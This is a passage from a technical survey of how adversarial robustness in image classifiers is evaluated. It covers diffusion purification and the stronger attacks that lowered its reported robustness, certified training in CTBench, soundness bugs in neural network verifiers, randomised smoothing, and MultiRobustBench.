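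Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and attacked images, after noise is added to both, become more alike as t* grows. This does not guarantee that a particular attacked image will get the right label at the t* they used. The method is appealing in practice because it does not require retraining the classifier and is not tied to one kind of attack.

### The 2022 evaluation

With a WideResNet-28-10 classifier on CIFAR-10, DiffPure had 89.02% clean accuracy and 70.64% robust accuracy against l-infinity perturbations of up to 8/255. The best adversarially trained network with the same architecture and no extra data had 65.24% robust accuracy. Nie and colleagues used AutoAttack and averaged each gradient over 20 random draws (expectation over transformation, or EOT). The attack was so slow that they tested only 512 images, so DiffPure's robust accuracy has a 95% margin of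 error of about four percentage points.

Computing a gradient through the purifier in the usual way requires storing the intermediate values of every denoising step, which can take more memory than a graphics card has. Nie and colleagues avoided this with the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second differential equation and uses the same amount of memory regardless of the number of steps. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on that of the numerical solver.

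In one of their own experiments, they removed the noise with a deterministic procedure. Clean accuracy rose slightly, to 90.79%, but robust accuracy was only 39.86%. They suggested that randomness was protecting the model, but their attack may also not have worked well against randomness.

### Better gradients

In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) replaced the adjoint method with ordinary backpropagation. To save memory, the attacker computes the gradient through a version of the purifier that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps, but the defence itself still runs in full. They ran PGD for 200 steps and, like Nie and colleagues, averaged over 20 draws. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy at 8/255 for DiffPure and three other defences that clean up the image.

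| Defence | Earlier kind of attack | With direct gradients |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 74.38% (PGD, adjoint method) | 46.84% |
| ADP | 66.91% (BPDA) | 33.48% |
| GDMP | 75.59% (BPDA) | 24.06% |
| DISCO | 47.18% (BPDA) | 0.00% |

GDMP is an example of how a weak attack can mislead a defence's designers as well as readers. It adds guidance, which keeps the purified image similar to the input. Under BPDA, the version without guidance and two versions with it all had accuracies between 74% and 76%. Under the stronger attack, accuracy was 38.44% without guidance, and 24.06% and 6.88% with it. Guidance had helped the attacker's changes survive purification, an effect that could not be seen in the BPDA results.

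AutoAttack was also a poor choice here. Even with the improved gradients, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 63.60% under AutoAttack, almost 17 points higher than under PGD. Lee and Kim therefore recommend PGD with averaged gradients for diffusion purification.

*ADBM* (2024) tested DiffPure with the full gradient, recomputing intermediate values instead of storing them. With the same numbers of steps and draws, DiffPure kept 45.83%, so the shorter purifier had been a good approximation. A version with deterministic denoising kept 41.21%, close to the 39.86% that Nie and colleagues had measured for theirs. But the random version scored about 25 points lower than in their study, so most of its original advantage over the deterministic one seems to have come from a weak attack.

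Both deterministic versions still add random noise at the start. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) went further and gave the attacker the random values. The usual threat model doesn't allow this, so the test is too harsh to serve as a security score, but it is useful for finding out where the robustness comes from. The paper concluded that these defences use randomness to evade effective attack directions and cannot remove the attacker's change.

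### When the random draws disagree

EOT works well if one change to the image can fool the model on most draws. Suppose instead that brightening a patch fools the model on half the draws and darkening it fools the model on the other half. The two gradients cancel, so the average gives the attacker no direction, even though either change alone would succeed half the time. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) call this the gradient dilemma in *DiffHammer*.

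Their attack estimates which draws share a weakness and gives the gradients from those draws more weight. It also saves time by sending the combined gradient back through only one representative run of the purifier instead of all ten. They tested DiffPure on 512 CIFAR-10 images with a larger classifier, WideResNet-70-16, and ran the purifier ten times on each image. For a perturbation limit of 8/255, the table shows the average accuracy over the ten runs and the share of images that the model classified correctly every time.

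| Attack | Average of ten runs | Correct on all ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.98% | 76.56% |
| BPDA | 70.74% | 36.72% |
| AutoAttack, adapted to diffusion | 57.60% | 33.79% |
| PGD | 52.73% | 31.05% |
| DiffHammer | 42.54% | 22.66% |

The PGD average is close to the 51.13% that Lee and Kim measured with the same classifier. Choosing the draws more carefully lowered the average by another ten points, and counting an image as correct only if it was classified correctly in all ten runs took off a further twenty. Much of the drop from 70.64% to 22.66% therefore comes from the change in scoring rather than from better attacks.

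Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, blame poor gradients instead. They found faults in the gradient code of earlier studies, including DiffHammer's. In some code, rounding made the time steps in the backward pass differ slightly from those in the forward pass. Code for guided purifiers omitted the gradient through the guidance. Most studies had also averaged the gradient over few random draws, because the standard attack code processed draws one at a time. Kassis and colleagues processed them in parallel and used up to 128 on CIFAR-10. Using 128 draws instead of ten cuts the random error in the average gradient by a factor of about 3.6.

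With these corrections, the worst-case accuracy of diffusion purification fell below 17.19%. Kassis and colleagues also report that ordinary gradient attacks then did better than attacks designed for diffusion, including DiffHammer. They argue that this is because the diffusion model is itself a neural network, so an attacker can use an accurate gradient through the whole system to find inputs that steer the diffusion model towards an image of the wrong class. The two teams disagree about why averaging had failed, but they agree that earlier tests greatly overstated the defence's robustness.

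### Which score fits which attacker

Suppose an altered image fools a randomised defence on 10% of draws. The chance that the image fails to fool the defence on all of 20 independent draws is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 0.12, so an attacker who can submit it 20 times has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker is much less likely to succeed if the defender purifies the image 21 times and takes a majority vote. The table assumes that all the wrong answers give the same label.

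| Chance of an error per draw | One submission | At least one error in 20 submissions | Majority of 21 draws wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 18% | practically never |
| 10% | 10% | 88% | about 1 in 700,000 |
| 60% | 60% | almost certain | 83% |

If an attacker gets only one try, the right score is the average over fresh draws. Testing each final image with a single fresh draw gives an unbiased but noisier estimate of this average over the test set, so Kassis and colleagues go too far in calling it statistically invalid if the aim is to estimate the average. But a single draw cannot show how the model would do against someone who tries again.

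If an attacker can retry, the score should be the worst result over as many random draws as the system permits. Wang and colleagues give the example of logging in, where one success is enough. If the login page blocks a user after ten failures, the score should be the worst of ten draws. Kassis and colleagues point out that a spam filter may have no such limit. An image that works on 1% of draws will then succeed eventually, so reporting the success rate for several numbers of tries is more informative.

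A defence should be scored by majority vote only if the deployed system votes, and the attack should then aim to change the vote. Voting protects images that are misclassified on fewer than half the random draws but makes errors more likely on the others, so it doesn't necessarily raise robust accuracy. Lee and Kim found that voting over 40 runs raised clean accuracy by 8.17 points at one setting but left robust accuracy about the same.

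The average error rate alone does not determine the worst-of-ten score. If every clean image had DiffPure's average error rate of 9.02%, only 39% of them would be classified correctly in all ten runs. The measured figure was 76.56%, because the errors were concentrated on certain images. Papers should also report the worst-of-ten score on clean images, as Wang and colleagues did, because many worst-of-ten failures occur even without an attack.

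Testers also have to separate the random draws used to build an attack from those used to score it. If an attack stops as soon as one draw produces an error, it may have found an image that fools the model only 10% of the time. Counting that image as a success would be fair for an attacker with many tries, but an attacker with one try would fail nine times in ten.

An ordinary adversarially trained network has no randomness, so it gives the same output each time it sees the same image, and all three scores are equal. DiffPure's worst-of-ten score is about 20 points lower than its average, so the choice of score matters when comparing the two kinds of defence.

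### Smooth changes and repaired versions

Diffusion purification with majority voting remained somewhat robust to attacks with an ordinary perturbation limit. Kassis and colleagues then used a low-frequency attack, adapted from work on removing image watermarks, which changes neighbouring pixels together. The purifier's noise dilutes large changes to individual pixels but is less effective against smooth changes over a wide area. The attack reduced robust accuracy to roughly 0%, even with voting.

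That attack counts against the broad claim that purification works against unfamiliar attacks, which was one of the main arguments for DiffPure. It doesn't refute a claim about changes of up to 8/255, because it uses a measure of visual similarity instead of the usual l-infinity limit.

*TARO* (2026) proposes a purifier intended to be more robust and tests it against this attack. Two standard baselines, one-step denoising and a version of DiffPure, fell to 0.0%, while TARO's best version remained substantially more robust. This result is encouraging, but it comes from the defence's own developers. TARO's best version also withstood adversarial examples made on that version of DiffPure, but this adds little because replaying examples made on another defence is a weak attack.

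An earlier repair by Lee and Kim purified each image eight times in a row, with less noise in the early rounds, and took a vote over ten such runs. Under their PGD attack, it raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from DiffPure's 46.84% to 55.82%. An adversarially trained network with the same architecture scored 66.01%. Lee and Kim did not design a new attack for the repaired defence, so 55.82% is probably too high.

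Old results for DiffPure still appear in new comparisons. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of coupled oscillators with random starting states. It reports 76.63% accuracy for this network on CIFAR-10 under the version of AutoAttack for randomised models, compared with 71.29% for DiffPure. The DiffPure figure is the original AutoAttack result on the larger classifier, where PGD with better gradients had already reduced accuracy to 51.13%.

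The figure for the new network is also doubtful. Adversarial examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50 reduced its accuracy to 70.59%, six points below its accuracy under the white-box attack. Transferred examples that do more damage than a white-box attack are one of the five warning signs of masked gradients described in 2018. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may lower the figure and do not present it as a worst case.

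### The same classifier without the defence

A purifier can greatly improve the robust accuracy of an ordinary classifier, which has almost none alone. Nie and colleagues also put DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained classifier and reported that the combination did better than the classifier alone. Under stronger attacks, the combination usually did worse. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

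| Classifier | Alone | Addition at test time | With the addition | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues' later network | 69.03% | Diffusion purification | 58.24% | Lee and Kim |
| TRADES | 55.32% | Diffusion purification | 54.02% | Lee and Kim |
| AWP, another form of adversarial training | 60.0% | DiffPure | 51.75% | Wang and colleagues |
| SODEF's base network | 53.69% | SODEF, a neural ODE block | 49.28% | Lee and Kim |

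The figure for AWP with DiffPure is an average over ten draws, and the worst-of-ten figure was about 35%. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) had similarly found in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* that none of the test-time defences they examined significantly improved on fixed models, and that some weakened the underlying model while requiring more computation for each prediction.

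Diffusion purification can add a great deal of computation. On CIFAR-10, Lee and Kim's repaired purifier takes 470 denoising steps per run and votes over ten runs, so it runs the diffusion model 4,700 times to classify one small image. On ImageNet, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) found in *Keep It Real* that classifying 100 images took over 60 minutes with purification and half a second without it. The defence therefore made each prediction more than 7,200 times slower.

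Comparing two defences on the same classifier architecture ignores the extra computation that purification uses for each prediction. The adversarially trained baseline could use some of that computation to run a larger network. Papers should report the time per prediction for both defences, and ideally include a baseline that uses a similar amount of computation in total. Slow defences also take a lot of computation to attack, which lowers the quality of the evidence. When Räber and colleagues attacked a simplified version of Lee and Kim's purifier, one high-end graphics card could process only 16 images a day.

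### Compression instead of diffusion

Räber and colleagues studied a faster way to clean up images, by compressing and decompressing them with a neural network before classification. Their most promising system, CRDR, can fill in plausible detail that compression has removed, such as the texture of leaves. The whole system takes only four times as long as the classifier alone. It also makes no random choices, so one run per image is enough to score it.

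Räber and colleagues tested several compressors on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 classifier. Their adaptive attacks included BPDA with a second network trained to imitate the compressor. This attack exposed clear gradient masking in a compressor called Hyperprior, which appeared to keep 78.84% accuracy under white-box PGD at a limit of 4/255, slightly more than its clean accuracy, but fell to 0.98% when attacked through the imitation network. Another compressor, CRDR, kept 34.50% accuracy under the strongest attack with realistic detail turned up, compared with 16.30% with it turned down. The researchers concluded that realism makes these defences harder to break and that gradient masking is not the reason.

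The main results for CRDR came from attacks with only ten steps. Räber and colleagues also ran PGD for more steps on 5,000 images and got these results for the more realistic version.

| PGD steps | Accuracy at 4/255 | Accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36.10% | 24.36% |
| 50 | 23.30% | 10.86% |
| 100 | 20.84% | 8.86% |
| 200 | 19.94% | 7.46% |
| 400 | 19.22% | 6.46% |

About half of the apparent robustness at 4/255 disappeared when the attack used more steps, and accuracy was still falling slowly at 400 steps. The realistic version remained well ahead of the less realistic one, which fell to 7.68%. This is reasonably good evidence that realism makes attacks harder, but the evidence that it makes a useful defence is weak. Räber and colleagues describe CRDR as about as robust as diffusion purification, but they compare its result under a ten-step attack with figures from another study's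 longer attack.

A better comparison is an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which had 64.02% clean accuracy and 37.89% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 in tests by Nie and colleagues. CRDR has slightly lower clean accuracy, 62.02% on the 5,000 images, and about half the ResNet-50's accuracy under attack. Adding CRDR to 11 leading ImageNet models from RobustBench also lowered every model's accuracy at 4/255, by 3.9 to 6.0 points.

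## CTBench: comparing defences by what can be proved

A better attack could still lower almost any of the robust accuracies reported so far. Certified accuracy, the share of test images with a proof of robustness, is a lower bound on robust accuracy. The proofs come from a verifier, a program that analyses every permitted change to an image at once. If the verifier is sound, meaning it never certifies an image that isn't robust, no attack using only the permitted changes can succeed on a certified image.

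For each image, a verifier may prove that the network is robust, find an adversarial example or run out of time. If it runs out of time, the image counts as uncertified, even if no adversarial example exists. A low certified accuracy can therefore mean that a network is easy to attack or that it is hard to analyse.

### Interval bound propagation

The simplest way to reason about many inputs together is interval bound propagation (IBP), which passes a range of values through the network one layer at a time. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025), in *CTBENCH*, give the example of a network with two inputs:

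$$y = 2-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$$

If an attacker can set each input anywhere between −1 and 1, the sum lies between −2 and 2. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, which leaves a range from 0 to 2. Subtracting that from 2 gives an output y between 0 and 2, so no input the attacker chooses can make y negative.

For a layer with weights W and biases b, IBP computes the centre c and half-width r of each new range from the old ones:

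$$c' = Wc+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r$$

Here |W| means the weights without their signs. On a single linear layer the result is exact. For the three-input model with weights (2, −1, 3), it gives the same 6ε as the worst-case attack. Over several layers the ranges become too wide, because IBP forgets that different units depend on the same inputs. Consider the score

$$0.5+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$$

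The first unit's output is never smaller than the second's, so the score is at least 0.5. IBP gives the first unit a range of 0 to 2 and the second a range of 0 to 1. It then allows for the impossible case in which the first is 0 and the second is 1, so its lower bound is −0.5 and the proof fails. A loose bound like this lowers certified accuracy but never produces a false proof.

Stronger verifiers split the problem into cases, a method called branch and bound. If x₁ + x₂ is at most 1, the second unit outputs zero and the score is at least 0.5. If the sum is between 1 and 2, the first unit outputs at least 1 and the second at most 1, so the score is still at least 0.5. Intervals are now enough to prove the result. But each unit that can be either active or inactive may double the number of cases, so verifying a large network can take far too long.

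### Certified training

The error in the intervals grows quickly with depth, so IBP proves almost nothing about an ordinary deep network. Certified training produces networks on which the bounds stay tight. In its basic form, it trains on an upper bound on the worst-case loss, whereas adversarial training uses PGD to estimate that loss from below. IBP computes an upper bound on how far each wrong class's score could exceed the correct class's score, and the trainer adjusts the weights as if every wrong class reached its bound at once.

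CROWN-IBP tightens the bound on the network's final output with linear functions. Later methods deliberately relax the requirement. SABR first runs PGD and then applies IBP only to a small box around the resulting image. TAPS uses IBP for the first part of the network and PGD for the rest. MTL-IBP simply mixes the two losses, with a weight τ:

$$L=(1-\tau)\,L_{\text{PGD}}+\tau\,L_{\text{IBP}}$$

These later losses are not true upper bounds, but the guarantee doesn't depend on them because a verifier checks the trained network separately. Training with crude intervals also tends to produce better networks than training with tighter bounds, apparently because tighter bounds make the loss less smooth.

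### Retuning the older methods

Papers on certified training often copied results for competing methods from earlier papers, even though the verifiers and time limits differed, and tended to tune the baselines poorly. For CTBench, Mao and colleagues put six certified training methods into one codebase, trained the same seven-layer network with each, tuned every method's settings and checked all the networks with the same verifier, MN-BaB. The table compares the certified accuracy of IBP, the oldest method, with that of MTL-IBP, one of the newest.

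| Dataset and l-infinity limit | IBP, published | MTL-IBP, published | IBP, retuned | MTL-IBP, retuned | Lead of MTL-IBP, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 97.95% | 98.38% | 98.26% | 98.37% | 0.43 → 0.11 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.10% | 93.62% | 93.80% | 93.90% | 0.52 → 0.10 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 52.85% | 63.24% | 55.99% | 64.41% | 10.39 → 8.42 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 34.97% | 35.44% | 35.28% | 35.41% | 0.47 → 0.13 |
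| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 17.87% | 26.09% | 19.82% | 27.73% | 8.22 → 7.91 |

On MNIST and on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, about three quarters of the lead disappeared. The 0.13 points that remain at 8/255 are 13 of the 10,000 test images. In a paired comparison, that difference would be statistically significant only if the two networks' results differed on fewer than about 45 images. Adding a very small penalty on large weights had a much larger effect, lowering IBP's certified accuracy at 8/255 from 35.28% to 34.36%.

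At the smaller limits on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, most of the lead survived, so MTL-IBP is a real improvement there. A likely reason is that the pure IBP loss constrains the network more than necessary. Mao and colleagues found that, at small limits, the networks with the highest certified accuracy had the loosest interval bounds. At large limits the relationship was much less clear.

For IBP on MNIST at 0.3, the published 93.10% rose to 93.18% in the new code with the old settings and to 93.80% after tuning, so most of this gain seems to come from tuning. In general, the effects of the new code and the tuning are hard to separate, because CTBench also corrected mistakes in how earlier code handled batch normalisation (layers that rescale values using averages over a batch of images), and these corrections made new settings possible. The published figures also had a small advantage because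 they were the best of three runs with different seeds, while CTBench used one fixed seed for every method.

Even CTBench had not tuned every method fully. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) gave each method 300 automated trials per benchmark and searched for the best trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy instead of a single best score. The next table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 for the trade-off points they chose to compare with CTBench.

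| Source of the figures | IBP | CROWN-IBP | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original papers | 52.85% | 53.97% | 63.24% |
| CTBench | 55.99% | 57.11% | 64.41% |
| Kaulen and colleagues | 55.99% | 60.94% | 64.54% |

MTL-IBP's lead over CROWN-IBP fell from 9.3 points to 7.3 and then to 3.6. CROWN-IBP's clean accuracy rose from 67.60% in CTBench to 76.33%. Part of the improvement came from giving some weight during training to the ordinary loss on clean images, a term that later work had dropped as unnecessary.

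At 8/255, all the methods' trade-off curves were close together. CTBench had found that MTL-IBP was 5.8 points more accurate than IBP on clean images at this limit. After the new search, the gap shrank to 3.2 points at nearly equal certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues concluded that progress at large limits has stalled.

All of these figures are probably somewhat too high, because researchers in this field usually tune on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues did the same so that their results would be comparable, then repeated the CIFAR-10 search after setting aside a fifth of the training images for tuning. The new results were worse for every method at 2/255 and almost always at 8/255. Some of the drop may come from training on fewer images.

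### Why adversarially trained networks score near zero

CTBench also includes plain adversarial training with PGD and a newer variant called EDAC. The table shows some of the benchmark's networks. "Attacked" means accuracy under AutoAttack for the adversarially trained networks, and under PGD combined with a search by the verifier for the others. Mao and colleagues consider the two tests about equally strong.

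| Dataset and limit | Training | Clean | Proved | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | PGD | 88.67% | about 0% | 72.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 67.69% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD | 78.71% | about 0% | 35.93% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | EDAC | 78.95% | about 0% | 42.48% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 52.71% | 35.34% | 36.11% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.28% | 35.41% | 36.02% |
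| MNIST, 0.3 | PGD | 99.43% | about 0% | 93.83% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | TAPS | 98.56% | 93.95% | 94.66% |

The network trained with PGD at 2/255 withstands strong attacks on 72.41% of images, yet the verifier could prove almost nothing about it. Adversarial training teaches a network to withstand attacks but does not directly make it easier to analyse. More of the network's units can switch between active and inactive within the perturbation limit. On MNIST at 0.1, the EDAC network had about three times as many such units as the IBP network. Tripling the number of these units can cube the number of cases the verifier may have to check, for example from a million to a million million million.

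The "about 0%" is a rough estimate. Mao and colleagues tried to certify the first ten test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and succeeded on none. If those images are typical, ten failures are compatible with a certified accuracy of up to 26%.

### Comparing proved and attacked figures

If one network's proved accuracy is higher than another's attacked accuracy, the first is definitely more robust on those images at that perturbation limit. On MNIST at a limit of 0.3, the TAPS network is robust on at least 93.95% of the test images and the PGD network on at most 93.83%, so no future attack can reverse their order. The EDAC network's accuracy under attack is 95.02%, which is above the TAPS network's proved accuracy, so the comparison between those two remains open.

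On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the proofs and attacks do not settle which network is more robust. MTL-IBP's true robust accuracy is between 64.41% and 67.69%, and the PGD network's could be anything up to 72.41%. The PGD network is probably more robust, since AutoAttack's estimates seem fairly accurate for adversarially trained networks. Someone who needs a guarantee would still have to choose MTL-IBP.

Comparing two networks' proved accuracies shows which one has more guarantees with a particular verifier, but not necessarily which one has the higher true robust accuracy. At 8/255, MTL-IBP has slightly higher proved accuracy than SABR but slightly lower accuracy under attack.

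At 8/255, MTL-IBP has a proved accuracy of 35.41% and an accuracy under attack of 36.02%. Only the second figure is comparable with the 73.71% under attack of the leading model on RobustBench, and even then the two networks differ in size and training data. CTBench's own PGD network is a fairer reference because it has the same architecture as the MTL-IBP network. Its accuracy under attack is almost the same, but its clean accuracy is 24 percentage points higher, which is roughly the clean accuracy lost in making robustness provable at this limit.

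Certified accuracy also depends on how long the verifier may spend on each image. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes newer networks, trained with MTL-IBP, that another verifier, α,β-CROWN, checked for up to 1,000 seconds per image.

| CIFAR-10 network | Clean | Proved | Out of time | Highest possible robust accuracy |
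|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| Wide, 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| Standard width, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| Wide, 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |

At 2/255, the wide network's certified accuracy is almost six points behind, but a faster verifier might put it ahead. Papers that report certified accuracy should therefore also report how often the verifier timed out. At 8/255, few images remain undecided, so better verifiers can add little. The certified accuracy of 35.49% at this radius is only half a point above the figure published for IBP in 2021, though clean accuracy has risen by eight points since then.

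However, more verification time does not always change the conclusions. When Kaulen and colleagues cut the time limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 seconds to 100, the set of best trade-offs stayed the same. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, total verification time fell from 1,311 hours to 208.

### Randomised smoothing

Another kind of certificate relies on sampling instead of an analysis of the network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to an image many times and return the label that an ordinary classifier gives most often. Suppose the classifier gives that label with a probability of at least p, where p is above one half. Then no change with an l-2 length below

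$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the smoothed answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.9, R is 0.64. The tester has to estimate p from samples, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, p is at least 0.9931 with 99.9% confidence, and R is 1.23. If all of 100,000 copies do, R rises to 1.91. At that confidence level, up to ten in every 10,000 certificates may be wrong on average.

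Smoothing works with any classifier and scales to large images. Cohen and colleagues used it to certify 49% of ImageNet test images at an l-2 limit of 0.5. Smoothing is much weaker for l-infinity limits. In a comparison by Mao and colleagues, a recent version certified at most 14.57% of CIFAR-10 images at a limit of 8/255.

Papers on smoothing often compare methods by the average certified radius, which can mislead. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) proved in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that a trivial classifier can achieve an arbitrarily large average. For example, a classifier that labels every image "cat" is right about cat images at any noise level, so its certified radius on those images has no limit. They also found that training methods which raised the average made models less robust on difficult images.

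### Bugs in verifiers

A bug in a verifier can produce false proofs and make a network look more robust than it is. One check that takes little compute is to attack every certified image, since a single successful attack shows that a proof is false. If the proofs are sound, a network's certified accuracy can't be higher than its accuracy under attack, and none of the results in CTBench violates this. But the attack may miss the same adversarial examples that the verifier overlooked.

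In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built networks with known adversarial examples. They chose random points close to the edge of the perturbation limit and trained small networks to misclassify those points by a narrow margin, while using adversarial training to make the networks robust everywhere else. They kept only the points that neither AutoAttack nor a very long PGD attack, with 5,000 steps and 1,000 restarts, could find. This left 206 hidden adversarial examples in 26 networks. Zimmermann and colleagues had planted adversarial examples to test attacks, but these can be used to test verifiers, because any claim to have proved robustness around one of the affected images is false.

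Three well-known verifiers made such claims. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT did so on networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each small patch of values with its mean. Both relied on the same library, which gave wrong bounds when neighbouring patches overlapped, a bug its developers have since fixed. The two verifiers would have agreed on false proofs, so agreement between tools is weak evidence if they share code. The third, a 2023 version of Marabou, made false claims for nearly all the hidden examples in vision transformers, another type of network, and the cause remains unknown.

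No verifier made a false claim on the ordinary convolutional and fully connected ReLU networks. CTBench's network is of this type and has no average pooling. This is somewhat reassuring, but Zhou and colleagues did not test MN-BaB.

In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 verifiers still gave at least one incorrect answer. An unfinished tool gave 955 of these answers, NeuralSAT gave 94 and the winner, α,β-CROWN, gave one. The totals combine false proofs with invalid or missing counterexamples, so they do not show how many proofs were wrong.

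Rounding can also invalidate a proof. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* describes an earlier certifier that rounded the effect of very small weights down to zero. As a result, it wrongly certified that no change to the input could alter the output of a network whose answer flips at zero. The 2025 paper presents a replacement whose code comes with a proof of correctness.

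Even a correct proof usually applies to an idealised network that computes with exact numbers. Real hardware rounds after each operation, so the order of operations can affect the result. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 instead of 1. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used such differences to build networks that work correctly in exact arithmetic but fail on particular hardware or software. Every verifier they tested gave wrong results for these networks. This is mainly a danger when an attacker has supplied the network. For an honestly trained one, rounding should matter only when two scores are almost equal.

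Ladner and colleagues hope that the competition will eventually require verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check. Users would then need to trust only the checker, which can be much simpler than the verifier.

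## MultiRobustBench: whether a result holds for other attacks and data

A proof of robustness and a score under attack both cover only the changes in their threat model. A photograph shifted one pixel to the left looks the same to a person, but a pixel at the edge of a dark object may go from black to white. That change is far outside an l-infinity limit of 8/255, so a network with high robust accuracy at that limit may still fail on the shifted image. Most of the results described so far use CIFAR-10 and the l-infinity distance, and some change when the attack, the limit or the data changes.

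### Nine kinds of attack on 16 models

In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) attacked 16 defended CIFAR-10 models in nine ways. Three attacks limit the l-1, l-2 or l-infinity distance. Two move pixels slightly (the StAdv and elastic attacks), one shifts colours, and two alter the numbers stored in a JPEG version of the image. The ninth limits LPIPS, a distance computed from a trained network's internal values that matches human judgements of similarity better than the usual measures. The team ran each attack at 20 strengths, making 180 attacks. No model had been trained on all nine kinds.

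Some attacks are much harder to resist than others, so the team compared each model with a specialist, a small network trained against the attack in question. The score for an attack P is the model's accuracy as a percentage of the specialist's. The benchmark then takes either the average or the minimum over all the attacks, with unaltered images counted as one more case:

$$\text{average}=\underset{P}{\mathrm{mean}}\;100\,\frac{\mathrm{acc}(P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)},\qquad \text{worst case}=\min_{P}\;100\,\frac{\mathrm{acc}(P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)}$$

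Suppose the specialists reach 80% against one attack and 50% against another, and a model reaches 60% and 5%. Its scores are 75 and 10, so its average is 42.5 and its worst case is 10.

The two rankings have no model in common in their top three places.

| Defence | Changes used in training | Clean accuracy | Place by average | Place by worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned noise, extra data | l-1, l-2 and l-infinity | 88.87% | 1st (67.76) | Below 3rd |
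| TRADES, synthetic images | l-2 | 91.79% | 2nd (65.44) | Below 3rd |
| Learned noise | l-1, l-2 and l-infinity | 81.45% | 3rd (63.54) | Below 3rd |
| Variation regularisation | LPIPS | 72.47% | 4th to 6th | 1st (3.30) |
| Perceptual adversarial training | LPIPS | 71.58% | 4th to 6th | 2nd (3.04) |
| Manifold regularisation | Random changes only | 72.14% | 4th to 6th | 3rd (2.47) |

A worst-case score of 3.30 means at least one attack cuts the model's accuracy to 3.3% or less. Random guessing gets 10% on CIFAR-10, so every model does worse than guessing under at least one attack.

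Dividing by the specialist's accuracy corrects for the difficulty of each attack, but the average still depends on which attacks the team included, as DEEPSEC's did. The worst-case ranking depends heavily on the most extreme settings. The l-infinity attacks go up to a limit of 0.1, more than three times the usual one, so a score near 3 doesn't mean the model fails at ordinary strengths. The gaps between the leading worst-case scores are tiny. The benchmark also averages over images before selecting the worst attack, so the worst-case scores may be too high.

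Dai and colleagues also checked whether common ways of improving l-infinity robustness help against many attacks. Of four ResNet sizes, the two smaller generally scored higher than the two larger. Adding a million synthetic images raised the average score but did not consistently raise the worst-case score, and with l-2 training it lowered the worst-case score. These experiments used somewhat weaker attacks than the leaderboard. Even so, a researcher who shows that a larger network or more data helps under one distance measure cannot assume it helps under others.

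### Curves of accuracy against the limit

Robust accuracy is often reported at a single perturbation limit. Finding the smallest change that fools the model on each image gives its robust accuracy at every limit. Dai and colleagues did this with a binary search over attack strengths.

Consider two invented models with these robust accuracies.

| l-infinity limit | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
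| 0 (clean) | 94% | 78% |
| 4/255 | 74% | 64% |
| 8/255 | 44% | 48% |
| 12/255 | 18% | 30% |
| 16/255 | 4% | 8% |

A paper that reported only the results at 4/255 would put A ahead by ten points, and one that reported only those at 8/255 would put B ahead by four. If we join the points with straight lines, the curves cross at about 6.9/255. The area under the curve is the same for both models, so it doesn't show which is better either. That depends on how large a change the attacker can make, and a reader who has the curves can compare the models at the limit that fits the application.

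A curve also shows whether a model is robust only at the limit used in training. A model trained for an l-2 limit of 0.50 should do almost as well at 0.51, so a sudden drop just past 0.50 would be a bad sign. However, a model's lead at large limits may come partly from a weak attack, since the exact MNIST results showed that PGD misses more adversarial examples at those limits.

### Scaling laws and a ceiling near 90%

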